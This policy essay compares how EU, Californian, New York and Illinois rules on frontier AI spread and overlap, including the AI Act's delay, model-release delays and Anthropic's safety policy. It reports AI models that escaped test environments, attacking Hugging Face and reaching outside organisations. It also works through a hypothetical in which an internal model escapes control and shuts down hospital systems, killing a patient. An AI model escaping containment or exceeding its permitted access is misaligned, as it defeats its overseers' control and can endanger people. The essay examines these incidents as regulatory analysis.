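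Bamberger and Mulligan want to keep legal standards flexible so that good practice can develop, but Waldman thinks that flexibility lets companies define the law to suit themselves. Enforcement probably determines which of them is right in a given case. Waldman notes that the FTC has averaged only about ten privacy cases a year, which leaves companies plenty of time to settle on their own interpretation before anyone challenges it. Neither study measured how much data companies collected or how many people they harmed, so the tracker study remains the better evidence on practice. Its results suggest that the GDPR changed companies' practices as well as their paperwork, at least where it legally applied.

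### The template that American states chose

In Bradford's terms, the Brussels effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules elsewhere and de jure when other governments adopt similar laws. Companies that already comply with EU rules have a reason to lobby for such laws, which impose the same costs on their domestic competitors. California's privacy law, in force since January 2020, borrowed several ideas from the GDPR, including rights to access, delete and transfer one's data. Peukert and colleagues thought other states might follow and converge on the strictest standard among them.

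In *The New Privacy Law*, Waldman examined forty state and eleven federal privacy proposals from a three-year period and found almost all of them roughly the same. They gave individuals rights over their data and relied on companies' internal compliance for continuing oversight. Many people attribute this similarity to the example of the GDPR and California, but Waldman disputes that explanation in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*. Whatever its cause, the similarity makes mapping easy, since a company can use one procedure for deletion requests in every state.

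About twenty US states had passed general privacy laws by the end of 2025, and most followed Virginia's 2021 law more closely than California's stricter one. Under the Virginia model, a company may generally use personal data for the purposes it discloses, and consumers who object to targeted advertising or the sale of their data must opt out. The company needs consent only for sensitive data, such as health information. Individuals cannot sue, and the state's attorney general must give a company 30 days to correct a violation before suing. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a company to have a legal basis before it processes any personal data.

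This template is weak by European standards, but it is stronger than having no general law, as was the case in most of these states before. It does require companies to assess the risks of certain kinds of processing, the type of duty that Waldman fears will become a formality.

States that share a template can still pass stricter laws later. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data outright and limits the collection of other personal data to what a company reasonably needs to provide the product or service a customer requested. If Bradford is right about indivisibility, some companies will find it easier to apply these limits to all Americans than to work out who lives in Maryland. Researchers could check this by repeating the tracker study for visitors from Maryland and from neighbouring states, before and after the law took effect.

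## Whether the EU AI Act is setting practice outside Europe

European leaders hoped the AI Act would spread abroad as the GDPR had. In 2019 Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen called for a GDPR for AI. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the Act and global standards, observes that EU policymakers deliberately used the logic of the Brussels effect when presenting their policies. The Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and in 2026 the EU postponed those for high-risk systems days before they were due to begin. So there is more evidence on what companies and governments outside Europe have written about the Act than on what they have done because of it.

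### A forecast from 2022

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tried to predict which parts of the Act would spread, almost two years before the EU adopted it. They worked from the Commission's April 2021 draft and refined Bradford's conditions.

Siegmann and Anderljung argue that the cost of making a separate version for Europe depends partly on when in development the two versions have to diverge. If compliance changes a fundamental feature, the company has to split the product early and maintain two sets of technology, which they call "early forking". But a company that only has to add a notice at the start of a chatbot conversation can easily do so for Europeans alone.

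Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the rules for high-risk systems to spread further than those on notices. The draft required developers to assess high-risk systems before sale against requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and accuracy. The Commission estimated that this would add 6–10% to the cost of developing such a system, and a study for the Commission put it as high as 17%. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would probably apply some of these requirements worldwide to medical devices and software that manages workers, but were less likely to do so for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

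| Part of the forecast | What they expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Companies likely to apply some requirements worldwide | Untested, since the duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Frontier models | A worldwide effect possible, though the draft had no specific duties for them | Duties in force since August 2025; Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the Code of Practice |
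| Notices about AI-generated content | At most a weak effect | Duties in force since August 2026, too recently to judge |
| Copying by the EU's trading partners | Likely for parts of the Act | A few countries, some only in part |
| Copying by the US federal government | Much less likely | No general AI law |
| Copying by US states | Plausible, particularly in California | Three states have similar frontier laws, but two of them copied California's definitions |

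The postponement leaves their most confident prediction untested. Their reasoning seems to apply even better to frontier models, which the draft hardly mentioned. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, and it cannot protect that model's weights from theft only in Europe. If it tests the model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU, customers everywhere get the tested model. But these developers had safety frameworks before the Act applied to them, so a worldwide practice that matches the Act may not have come from it.

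### Companies that cite the Act

The most widely reported evidence of a Brussels effect in AI comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the foundation analysed 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 13% had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it were headquartered outside the EU.

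These percentages imply that about 205 companies cited the Act. About 96 of them, or 3% of all the companies in the dataset, were based outside the EU. American companies were the largest national group among the non-EU companies, at about 34 (35%). The foundation says the effect "is not yet broad-based".

The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 2,973 are EU companies. If a quarter were, for example, about 15% of EU companies would have cited the Act, compared with 4% of the others.

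The Act covers foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU, as Hajdari's article explains, so the article's claim that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act cannot be true of all of them. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats this extraterritorial reach as a separate kind of Brussels effect from copying by foreign legislatures. Extraterritorial reach also differs from voluntary compliance. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany may cite the Act because it has to comply there. The Act would be setting practice abroad if the company also ran the same checks on the software it sells in Ohio, but a citation does not show whether it does.

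A citation shows that someone at the company has paid attention to the Act, and it may show that the company has mapped the Act's requirements. It does not show that the company tests its systems differently or has stopped using a system that failed a test.

The rest of the data suggests that companies' governance documents are ahead of their practice. Companies that cite the Act tend to have an AI strategy, board oversight and some openness about their data, and the non-EU companies among them do better on these measures than EU companies. This may only mean that companies that already take governance seriously are more likely to mention a foreign law. Checks on what AI systems do are much rarer. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of companies in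 the dataset conduct no AI impact assessments.

Because the foundation relied on public information, it would miss a company that runs such assessments without disclosing them, and it would not detect whether a company ignores a policy it has published. An opinion article on the same data, The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, is optimistic about the Act's reach but warns that "influence is not the same as impact". It also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning their services only for Europe.

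### Models withheld from Europe

Companies can also respond to strict rules by keeping a product out of the EU. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measures how often this happened with language models. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its availability in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

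The study found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. The study lists 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately, and tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

Privacy law explained more of the regulatory delays than the AI Act did, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Image, audio and video features faced greater barriers than text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers'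 warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

The figure of 56 may be too high, because public sources often repeat a company's own explanation. Euronews (2026) notes that technology companies increasingly blame EU rules for late launches, and a company would rather blame a regulator than admit its product was not ready. The gap between the EU and the UK is harder to explain by companies shifting blame. Their privacy laws are broadly similar, and GovAI attributes the gap to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

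A model withheld from Europe cannot contribute to a common floor, because the company has no need to adapt the version it releases elsewhere to European rules. If the company later changes the model to release it in Europe, the rule raises the floor after a delay if the new version is released worldwide, but protects Europeans at most if only the European version changes.

Claude 3 Opus was the highest-performing model when Anthropic released it. European developers could build on it from the first day, but Anthropic released the web app in the EU 71 days later than in the United States. So companies can hold back a consumer product in one region while selling the underlying model everywhere. This is what the early-forking argument would predict, and it suggests that rules on apps will spread less than rules on training, security or testing.

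Most releases reached Europe on time, so the market seems valuable enough to keep companies there. Delays became less common, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. But developers restricted some models, such as Claude Mythos, to selected customers, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew two models entirely because of US export controls. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now limit European access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

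### Few governments have copied it

Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to adopt parts of the Act, particularly those with close trade ties to the EU. An undated article by CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that few had done so by about 2025. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. Canada and Brazil were drafting similar laws, but neither had finished. Canada's bill lapsed when its parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Brazil's had passed the Senate after industry pressure weakened some of the provisions on high-risk systems.

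Peru is the clearest imitator in CEPA's account. It has two laws that follow the European model, though analysts doubt it has the oversight to enforce them. Privacy Laws & Business also names Chile as a country copying the Act. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but it belongs to the EU's single market, so it is a weak example of voluntary imitation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, borrows much of the EU AI Act's vocabulary, including references to risk, transparency and "high-impact" systems, but its requirements and penalties are much weaker. Developers only have to file a risk review, without an outside audit, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000. The EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. A crosswalk between the two laws would have many matching headings, but a developer would have much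 less reason to change its practice for South Korea.

The number of countries that copy an EU law is weak evidence of how companies behave. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that more than a dozen countries imitated the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but the directive led to little litigation even in the EU.

CEPA gives several reasons for the lack of interest in the AI Act. The law is complicated even for European lawyers, it came before international bodies had agreed on an approach, and its assessments impose costs before a product earns anything. Most governments also see AI as an opportunity, far more than they ever saw privacy violations as one. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) likewise finds the effect less apparent than when the EU was regulating online shopping and social media.

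Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules might spread to American states, so the American frontier laws could count as a success for their forecast. But they also anticipated a "California effect", in which California's rules would influence other American laws, and that better describes how New York and Illinois came to share California's definitions. If CSIS is right that the wider convergence came from shared negotiations, the EU helped shape the common minimum standards but did not simply export them.

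### How the EU moved its own standard

In September 2025, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed delaying the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The following July, the EU delayed a large part of it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

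Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education. For AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The delay therefore gives companies more time to launch products that can avoid the requirements for years.

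According to the regulation, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the duties. This weakens one of the reasons for the 2022 forecast, which treated the EU's ability to write workable rules as one of the conditions for their spread. A company in Tokyo or Toronto that wanted to follow the Act early would have had to guess what the standards would require.

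The Omnibus also changes the rules themselves, partly to reduce overlap. AI in machinery, for instance, fell under both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. The Commission must now write the AI requirements into the machinery law, so manufacturers have one set of rules. For other products, it can lift particular AI Act duties where existing product law protects people equally well. If the Commission gets the details right, these changes will remove duplicate work without lowering protection.

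Other changes do weaken the Act. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. But the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image generator if its developer has not taken reasonable precautions, so describing safeguards without putting them in place is not enough.

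Companies and governments that had been preparing for the original Act are now less certain what to prepare for. Early compliance may still be useful, since most of the high-risk requirements remain. But the delay benefited those that waited, and they may wait again as December 2027 approaches. The delay did not cover the duties for frontier models, so the EU's influence on frontier developers now depends mainly on how it enforces those duties.

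### Enforcement against frontier developers

The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it can demand documents, request access to models, evaluate them, and fine a company up to 3% of its global revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

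Few staff are available to use these powers. The Next Web put the enforcement unit at 36 people, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 work on AI safety. Fortune (2026) wrote that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures may count different groups, but they suggest that a few dozen specialists cover the whole industry.

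The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but some had not done so when enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed 39 summaries and found 20 others missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Many of the published summaries were vague. Google used one summary for a whole family of models despite significant differences between them, whereas Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones.

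The office prefers to begin with informal discussions, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues" (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It moved on to formal requests within weeks. By 26 August the Commission had asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety and security measures and how they train their models (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

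OpenAI and Anthropic drew particular attention because their models had broken out of test environments. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said that the office's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

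That question is about what the companies do, but they will answer it with documents. To check the answers, the office would need to learn how the test environments work in practice. Access to a finished model would reveal little about this. Interviews with staff might reveal more, and Fortune reports that the Commission reserves the right to conduct them.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes the Commission's more cautious position that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

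The Commission may lack the authority to punish either incident. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they occurred during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act will do little to regulate one of the most dangerous stages of development, even when a company's published documents are fully compliant.

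If the Commission prevails, its influence could extend well beyond Europe, because companies can't easily improve test environments or the security of model weights for Europe alone. But OpenAI and Anthropic already had strong reasons to improve containment after such embarrassing failures, so better containment alone would not show that the Act had worked. The evidence would be stronger if the Commission demanded a specific safeguard that neither company had planned, and the companies then adopted it at their American sites.

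## The frontier AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois compared

The developers that the AI Office is questioning must also comply with the laws of three American states, which resemble each other far more than they resemble the EU's rules. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois then copied most of its text. The EU's Code of Practice had different drafters, and the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work on its safety chapter, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page.

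The table compares that chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) with California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). For the Code, it also draws on *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies.

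| | EU Code, safety chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Signatories with models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | As in California | As in California |
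| Safety framework | Required | Public, on ten topics | The same topics, "in detail" | The same topics, from 2028 |
| Model reports | To the AI Office | Public, no later than release | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Incident deadlines | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California |
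| Audits | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | None | None | Annual audit of compliance, from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; yearly notice of the policy | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel; special court remedies | No provisions | As in California, without the special remedies |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

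All three states define a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU also counts harms that the states leave out, such as violations of fundamental rights.

### Counting the overlap

The next table sorts the duties by how closely they match. A duty is something a developer must do or must not do, and closely related clauses count as one duty. Definitions, penalties, optional routes to compliance and the authorities' own tasks do not count. "Same words" refers only to the three state laws, since the Code has its own wording, and allows for differences in punctuation, dates, cross-references and the names of authorities. The Code's duties come from Kodama and Chen's guide and from a summary of its incident rules by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

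| Group | Duties | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Same duty in the same words in all three states | 8 | Cover ten listed topics in the safety framework; review it every year; publish and justify changes within 30 days; publish seven basic facts about a new model; for large developers, add four summaries about its risks; make no misleading statements about risk or compliance; explain redactions and keep the full text for five years; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours to an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
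| Same duty with different definitions, deadlines or details, in at least two regimes | 8 | Write and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents; send regular summaries of risks from internal use; do not retaliate against whistleblowers; tell employees their rights; run an internal reporting channel; register with the state; pay a share of the state's costs |
| Duty in one regime only | 12 | Illinois (3): hire an independent auditor every year; publish the audit report; make risk summaries machine-readable. EU (9): send follow-up reports on incidents; analyse their root causes; look for incidents in outside sources; help users and other developers report them; set and meet a security goal; give evaluators enough access and time; use outside evaluators; fund risk teams properly; protect those teams' independence |

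The EU's count of nine is a minimum, because the Code has more measures than the two summaries cover. California and New York have no unique duties, but New York's list may grow because its law lets the state write further rules, including reporting and publication requirements.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as one duty. If each of the ten framework topics, seven basic facts and four summaries counted separately, the first group would rise from 8 duties to 26, and its share of the total from 29% to 57%, although the laws would be no more alike. Anyone who quotes a percentage of overlap between two rulebooks should therefore say what they counted.

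The copying left cross-reference errors in the New York and Illinois laws. In California's law, the section on transparency contains the duty to send the state summaries of internal-use risks. New York moved that duty to the section on reporting, but the clause that keeps the summaries confidential still refers to the transparency section. In Illinois, the clause that keeps whistleblowers' reports confidential cites a section unrelated to whistleblowers.

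California's law also defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. Under the reporting rules, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The whistleblower rules also count a theft that results in property damage, and this broader definition determines which employees get the special protections. A developer that used the reporting definition for both purposes could leave some of those employees out.

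Published comparisons are useful but can be wrong about details that matter. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the Act sets 72 hours, so a developer that relied on the comparison could file 12 days late. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), presents the anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly reports to directors, as an improvement on California's law. California's law, in force since January 2026, has the same channel in almost the same words. Some mapping work is therefore unavoidable even between near-identical laws, because someone has to read the originals.

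### One incident under all four regimes

Suppose a developer with several billion dollars in revenue has signed the Code and sells a model in all four jurisdictions. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, it learns that a copy of the model its engineers were using internally has escaped their control and shut down computers at hospitals in Chicago and Lyon. A patient in Chicago has died because of the shutdown, and the copy is still active.

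| Deadline | Recipient | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as the police | Disclosure of the danger, under all three state laws |
| Wednesday 3 March | EU AI Office | A first report, because the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's Department of Financial Services | The date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description |
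| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | The same |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same |
| 31 March, then at least every four weeks | EU AI Office | Updates until the developer has resolved the incident |
| 60 days after resolution | EU AI Office | A final report |

The EU has a separate ten-day deadline for deaths, but the developer can meet it by including the patient's death in its first report.

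The alert on Tuesday protects people the most, because the police or a public safety agency could warn other hospitals to disconnect their systems. All three states have the same clause, so one call could probably satisfy all of them.

The state reports that follow are mostly repetition, because the developer can send the text of its New York report to Illinois and California. The copies inform more authorities but add no facts. They also take little extra work. The difficult part is deciding whether the incident qualifies, and the three states define a qualifying incident identically, so the company's lawyers need to decide only once. They do have to work out when the deadline starts. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" from when it has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The law does not specify which prevails, so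 a careful company will use the earlier.

The EU's reports take much more work, and they add much more. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must cover the timeline, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action. The developer therefore has to find out why its engineers lost control of the model, and the four-weekly updates make it harder to let the investigation lapse. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025), and it has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal is unsure whether this principle will hold, and if it doesn't, companies will have a reason to write as little as they can.

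A fix made after the incident could also satisfy several laws at once. If the developer changes its safety framework to limit what internal models can reach, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. One web page is enough for California and New York, and for Illinois from 2028. An employee who thinks the company is hiding something has special protection in California and Illinois, but New York's AI law doesn't provide it, so an employee there would have to rely on general employment law.

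Now suppose the hospitals lost their computers for a day but nobody was hurt. The EU's two-day deadline would still apply. The states would probably not require a report unless the model had also deceived its developer, because there was no injury and the damage was far too small to count as catastrophic. Engineers can learn from near misses like this before anyone dies. In these cases, the difference in what must be reported matters far more than the difference between 72 hours and 15 days.

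The states could remove the repetition by accepting each other's reports, which ONCD calls reciprocity. None of the three laws allows this, but each lets the state designate a federal requirement at least as strict as its own, which a developer can then follow to comply. In New York, the developer would still have to send the state a copy. In Illinois, the federal rule would also have to require independent audits, but following it could satisfy the whole Act, not just the part on incidents. These provisions will have no effect until the federal government adopts a suitable rule.

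### How New York's bill became more like California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. The bill was tougher than SB 53 and quite different from it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, she announced that the legislature had agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The amendments repeal the first version and replace it with a text that is mostly California's.

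The most important loss was a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk, which CSIS notes was in an earlier version of the bill but not the final one. None of the three final state laws has such a ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the rewrite also left out the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The first version would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after it became law, and the final version takes effect more than nine months later.

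The final law also covers a different set of companies. The original version applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks legislators were worried about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose distilled model came out in January 2025. The final text uses California's revenue threshold instead and does not mention distillation.

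The rewrite strengthened New York's law in some ways. The law now covers the risk that a model escapes human control, and the threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths to 50. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and requires frameworks to describe the company's approach "in detail", which California does not. The amended law also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. The department wrote the cybersecurity regulation that New York's banks must follow, so it has experience writing and enforcing detailed requirements for large companies.

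New York's rewrite removed much of the mapping work for developers, since one framework can now serve both New York and California if it is detailed enough for New York. But it also removed substantive duties, which wasn't necessary to reduce the mapping. New York could have adopted California's definitions and kept its own audits, which is roughly what Illinois did a few months later.

### Independent audits in Illinois

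Illinois became the first state to require independent audits with the law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Legislators in California and New York had tried earlier to require outside scrutiny. California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. Both states' final laws instead require large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

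From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to comply. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.

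The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and suggests improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given the authority to carry out the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The audit covers the Act's provisions on safety frameworks and model reports. In the hospital example, the auditor would check the developer's incident procedures, because every framework must describe them, but the audit would not cover the 72-hour deadline itself. A greater weakness is that the auditor checks the company against a framework the company wrote itself. A developer with an ambitious framework could therefore be more likely to fail than one with a modest framework.

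It is also unclear how thoroughly auditors will investigate. Some of the outside assessors in Waldman's privacy cases took companies at their word. Illinois's rules on access should help, but the state has a right only to the redacted report, so it will struggle to check the auditor's work. CSIS worries that penalties for auditors could discourage small research groups from doing audits, but the final Act has no such penalties and fines only large developers.

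An audit that only compares documents with clauses would be an expensive form of mapping, but one that found the safety lead had no real say over releases could change the developer's practice. The second kind is more powerful because the states' laws overlap. California and New York can also fine a developer for not following its own framework, and their attorneys general can read the audit report on the company's website. A deviation found by an Illinois auditor could therefore lead to a penalty in California, even though California's law requires no audit.

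### Is the common floor higher than existing practice?

CSIS found four measures in every text it compared, ranging from safety frameworks to risk mitigation. These measures were already common among leading developers, and the laws that passed were the ones that stayed close to this practice. A California Assembly committee described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee). CSIS suggests that SB 53's success had a "lock-in effect", because other states' bills moved quickly towards its text once it was final. The same core measures have since appeared in a draft federal bill that would temporarily override some state laws.

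Illinois is a partial exception. Its audit requirement goes beyond what California and New York could agree on, and it became law only ten months after SB 53. So a shared template does not stop a state from adding stricter requirements. New York also added a shorter reporting deadline and more detailed frameworks, but only Illinois has added audits.

California and New York built their laws on existing practice. Both laws include a finding that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. For a company that already had a good framework, the state laws mostly add legal force and information for the government. The company can no longer quietly ignore its framework, although this also gives its lawyers a reason to promise less. It must also report serious incidents and send the states regular summaries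 of the risks from models it uses internally, which the public would otherwise rarely hear about.

The state laws set almost no minimum standard for safety itself. A large developer must describe how it secures its model weights, for example, but it could comply by honestly describing weak security and then maintaining it. The EU's Code is more demanding. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must protect their models at least against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out, and against outside attackers who do not work for a state. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the new model is about as safe as an existing one or safer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter a minimum standard of practice.

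Even the Code may not require much more than the leading companies had already promised. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found a great deal of agreement between the Code and the companies' published frameworks. But the companies' practice was weaker than their documents. CSIS also cites a rating by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the best company scored 34% for risk management, and a tracker of the Seoul commitments in which only Anthropic got a grade above C. If these ratings are roughly right, the common floor could still raise standards at the leading companies, but mainly by making them do what they had already promised.

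The effect on laggards depends on their size. A company with more than $500 million in revenue and no framework now has to write one and follow it. The state laws cover any developer whose models people can use in those states, wherever the developer is based. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that includes every major frontier developer in the world, though collecting a fine from a company without American offices would be harder.

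Smaller developers have fewer duties under the state laws. If they train a model above 10²⁶ operations, they must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. But in all three states, the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue could therefore fail to report a fatal incident without facing these fines, though California and Illinois would still protect a safety employee who reported it. The state laws impose no duties for models below 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the AI Office can also apply the EU's rules to individual models below it, so the EU is better placed to deal with efficient models that are dangerous despite their small size.

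Refusing to sign the Code does not spare a company much work either. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which non-signatories such as Meta are expected to explain how they comply with the AI Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the Code's. These companies may also receive more requests for information. A non-signatory may therefore have to do more mapping than a signatory.

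It is unclear which companies the state laws cover, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use. CSIS, relying on estimates by the research group Epoch AI from May 2026, thought that only OpenAI and xAI had models above the threshold. Kodama and Chen treat Anthropic and Google as covered too. From January 2027, large developers must register in New York and Illinois, and both states must publish a list of those that have, which will largely settle the question. The lists make registration more than paperwork, because outsiders will be able to see which large companies have accepted that the rules apply to them and ask about any that are missing.

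Evidence on incidents will arrive more slowly. California's first annual incident report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The states will publish only anonymous, combined information, so readers won't be able to tell whether lagging developers reported any incidents.

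## How Anthropic and other developers fitted their safety policies to the laws

The leading developers had safety policies before these laws existed, so each had to decide whether to adapt its policy or write a second document for regulators. Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which addresses SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its original policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is still voluntary. Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic rewrote the RSP and dropped that policy's best-known promise.

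### The promise that Anthropic dropped

The first RSP, from September 2023, was the first safety framework from any frontier developer. It said that if a model became dangerous in specified ways, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, mainly guards against people with limited resources and expertise who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

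Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many people concluded that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. But the policy had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it changed between versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

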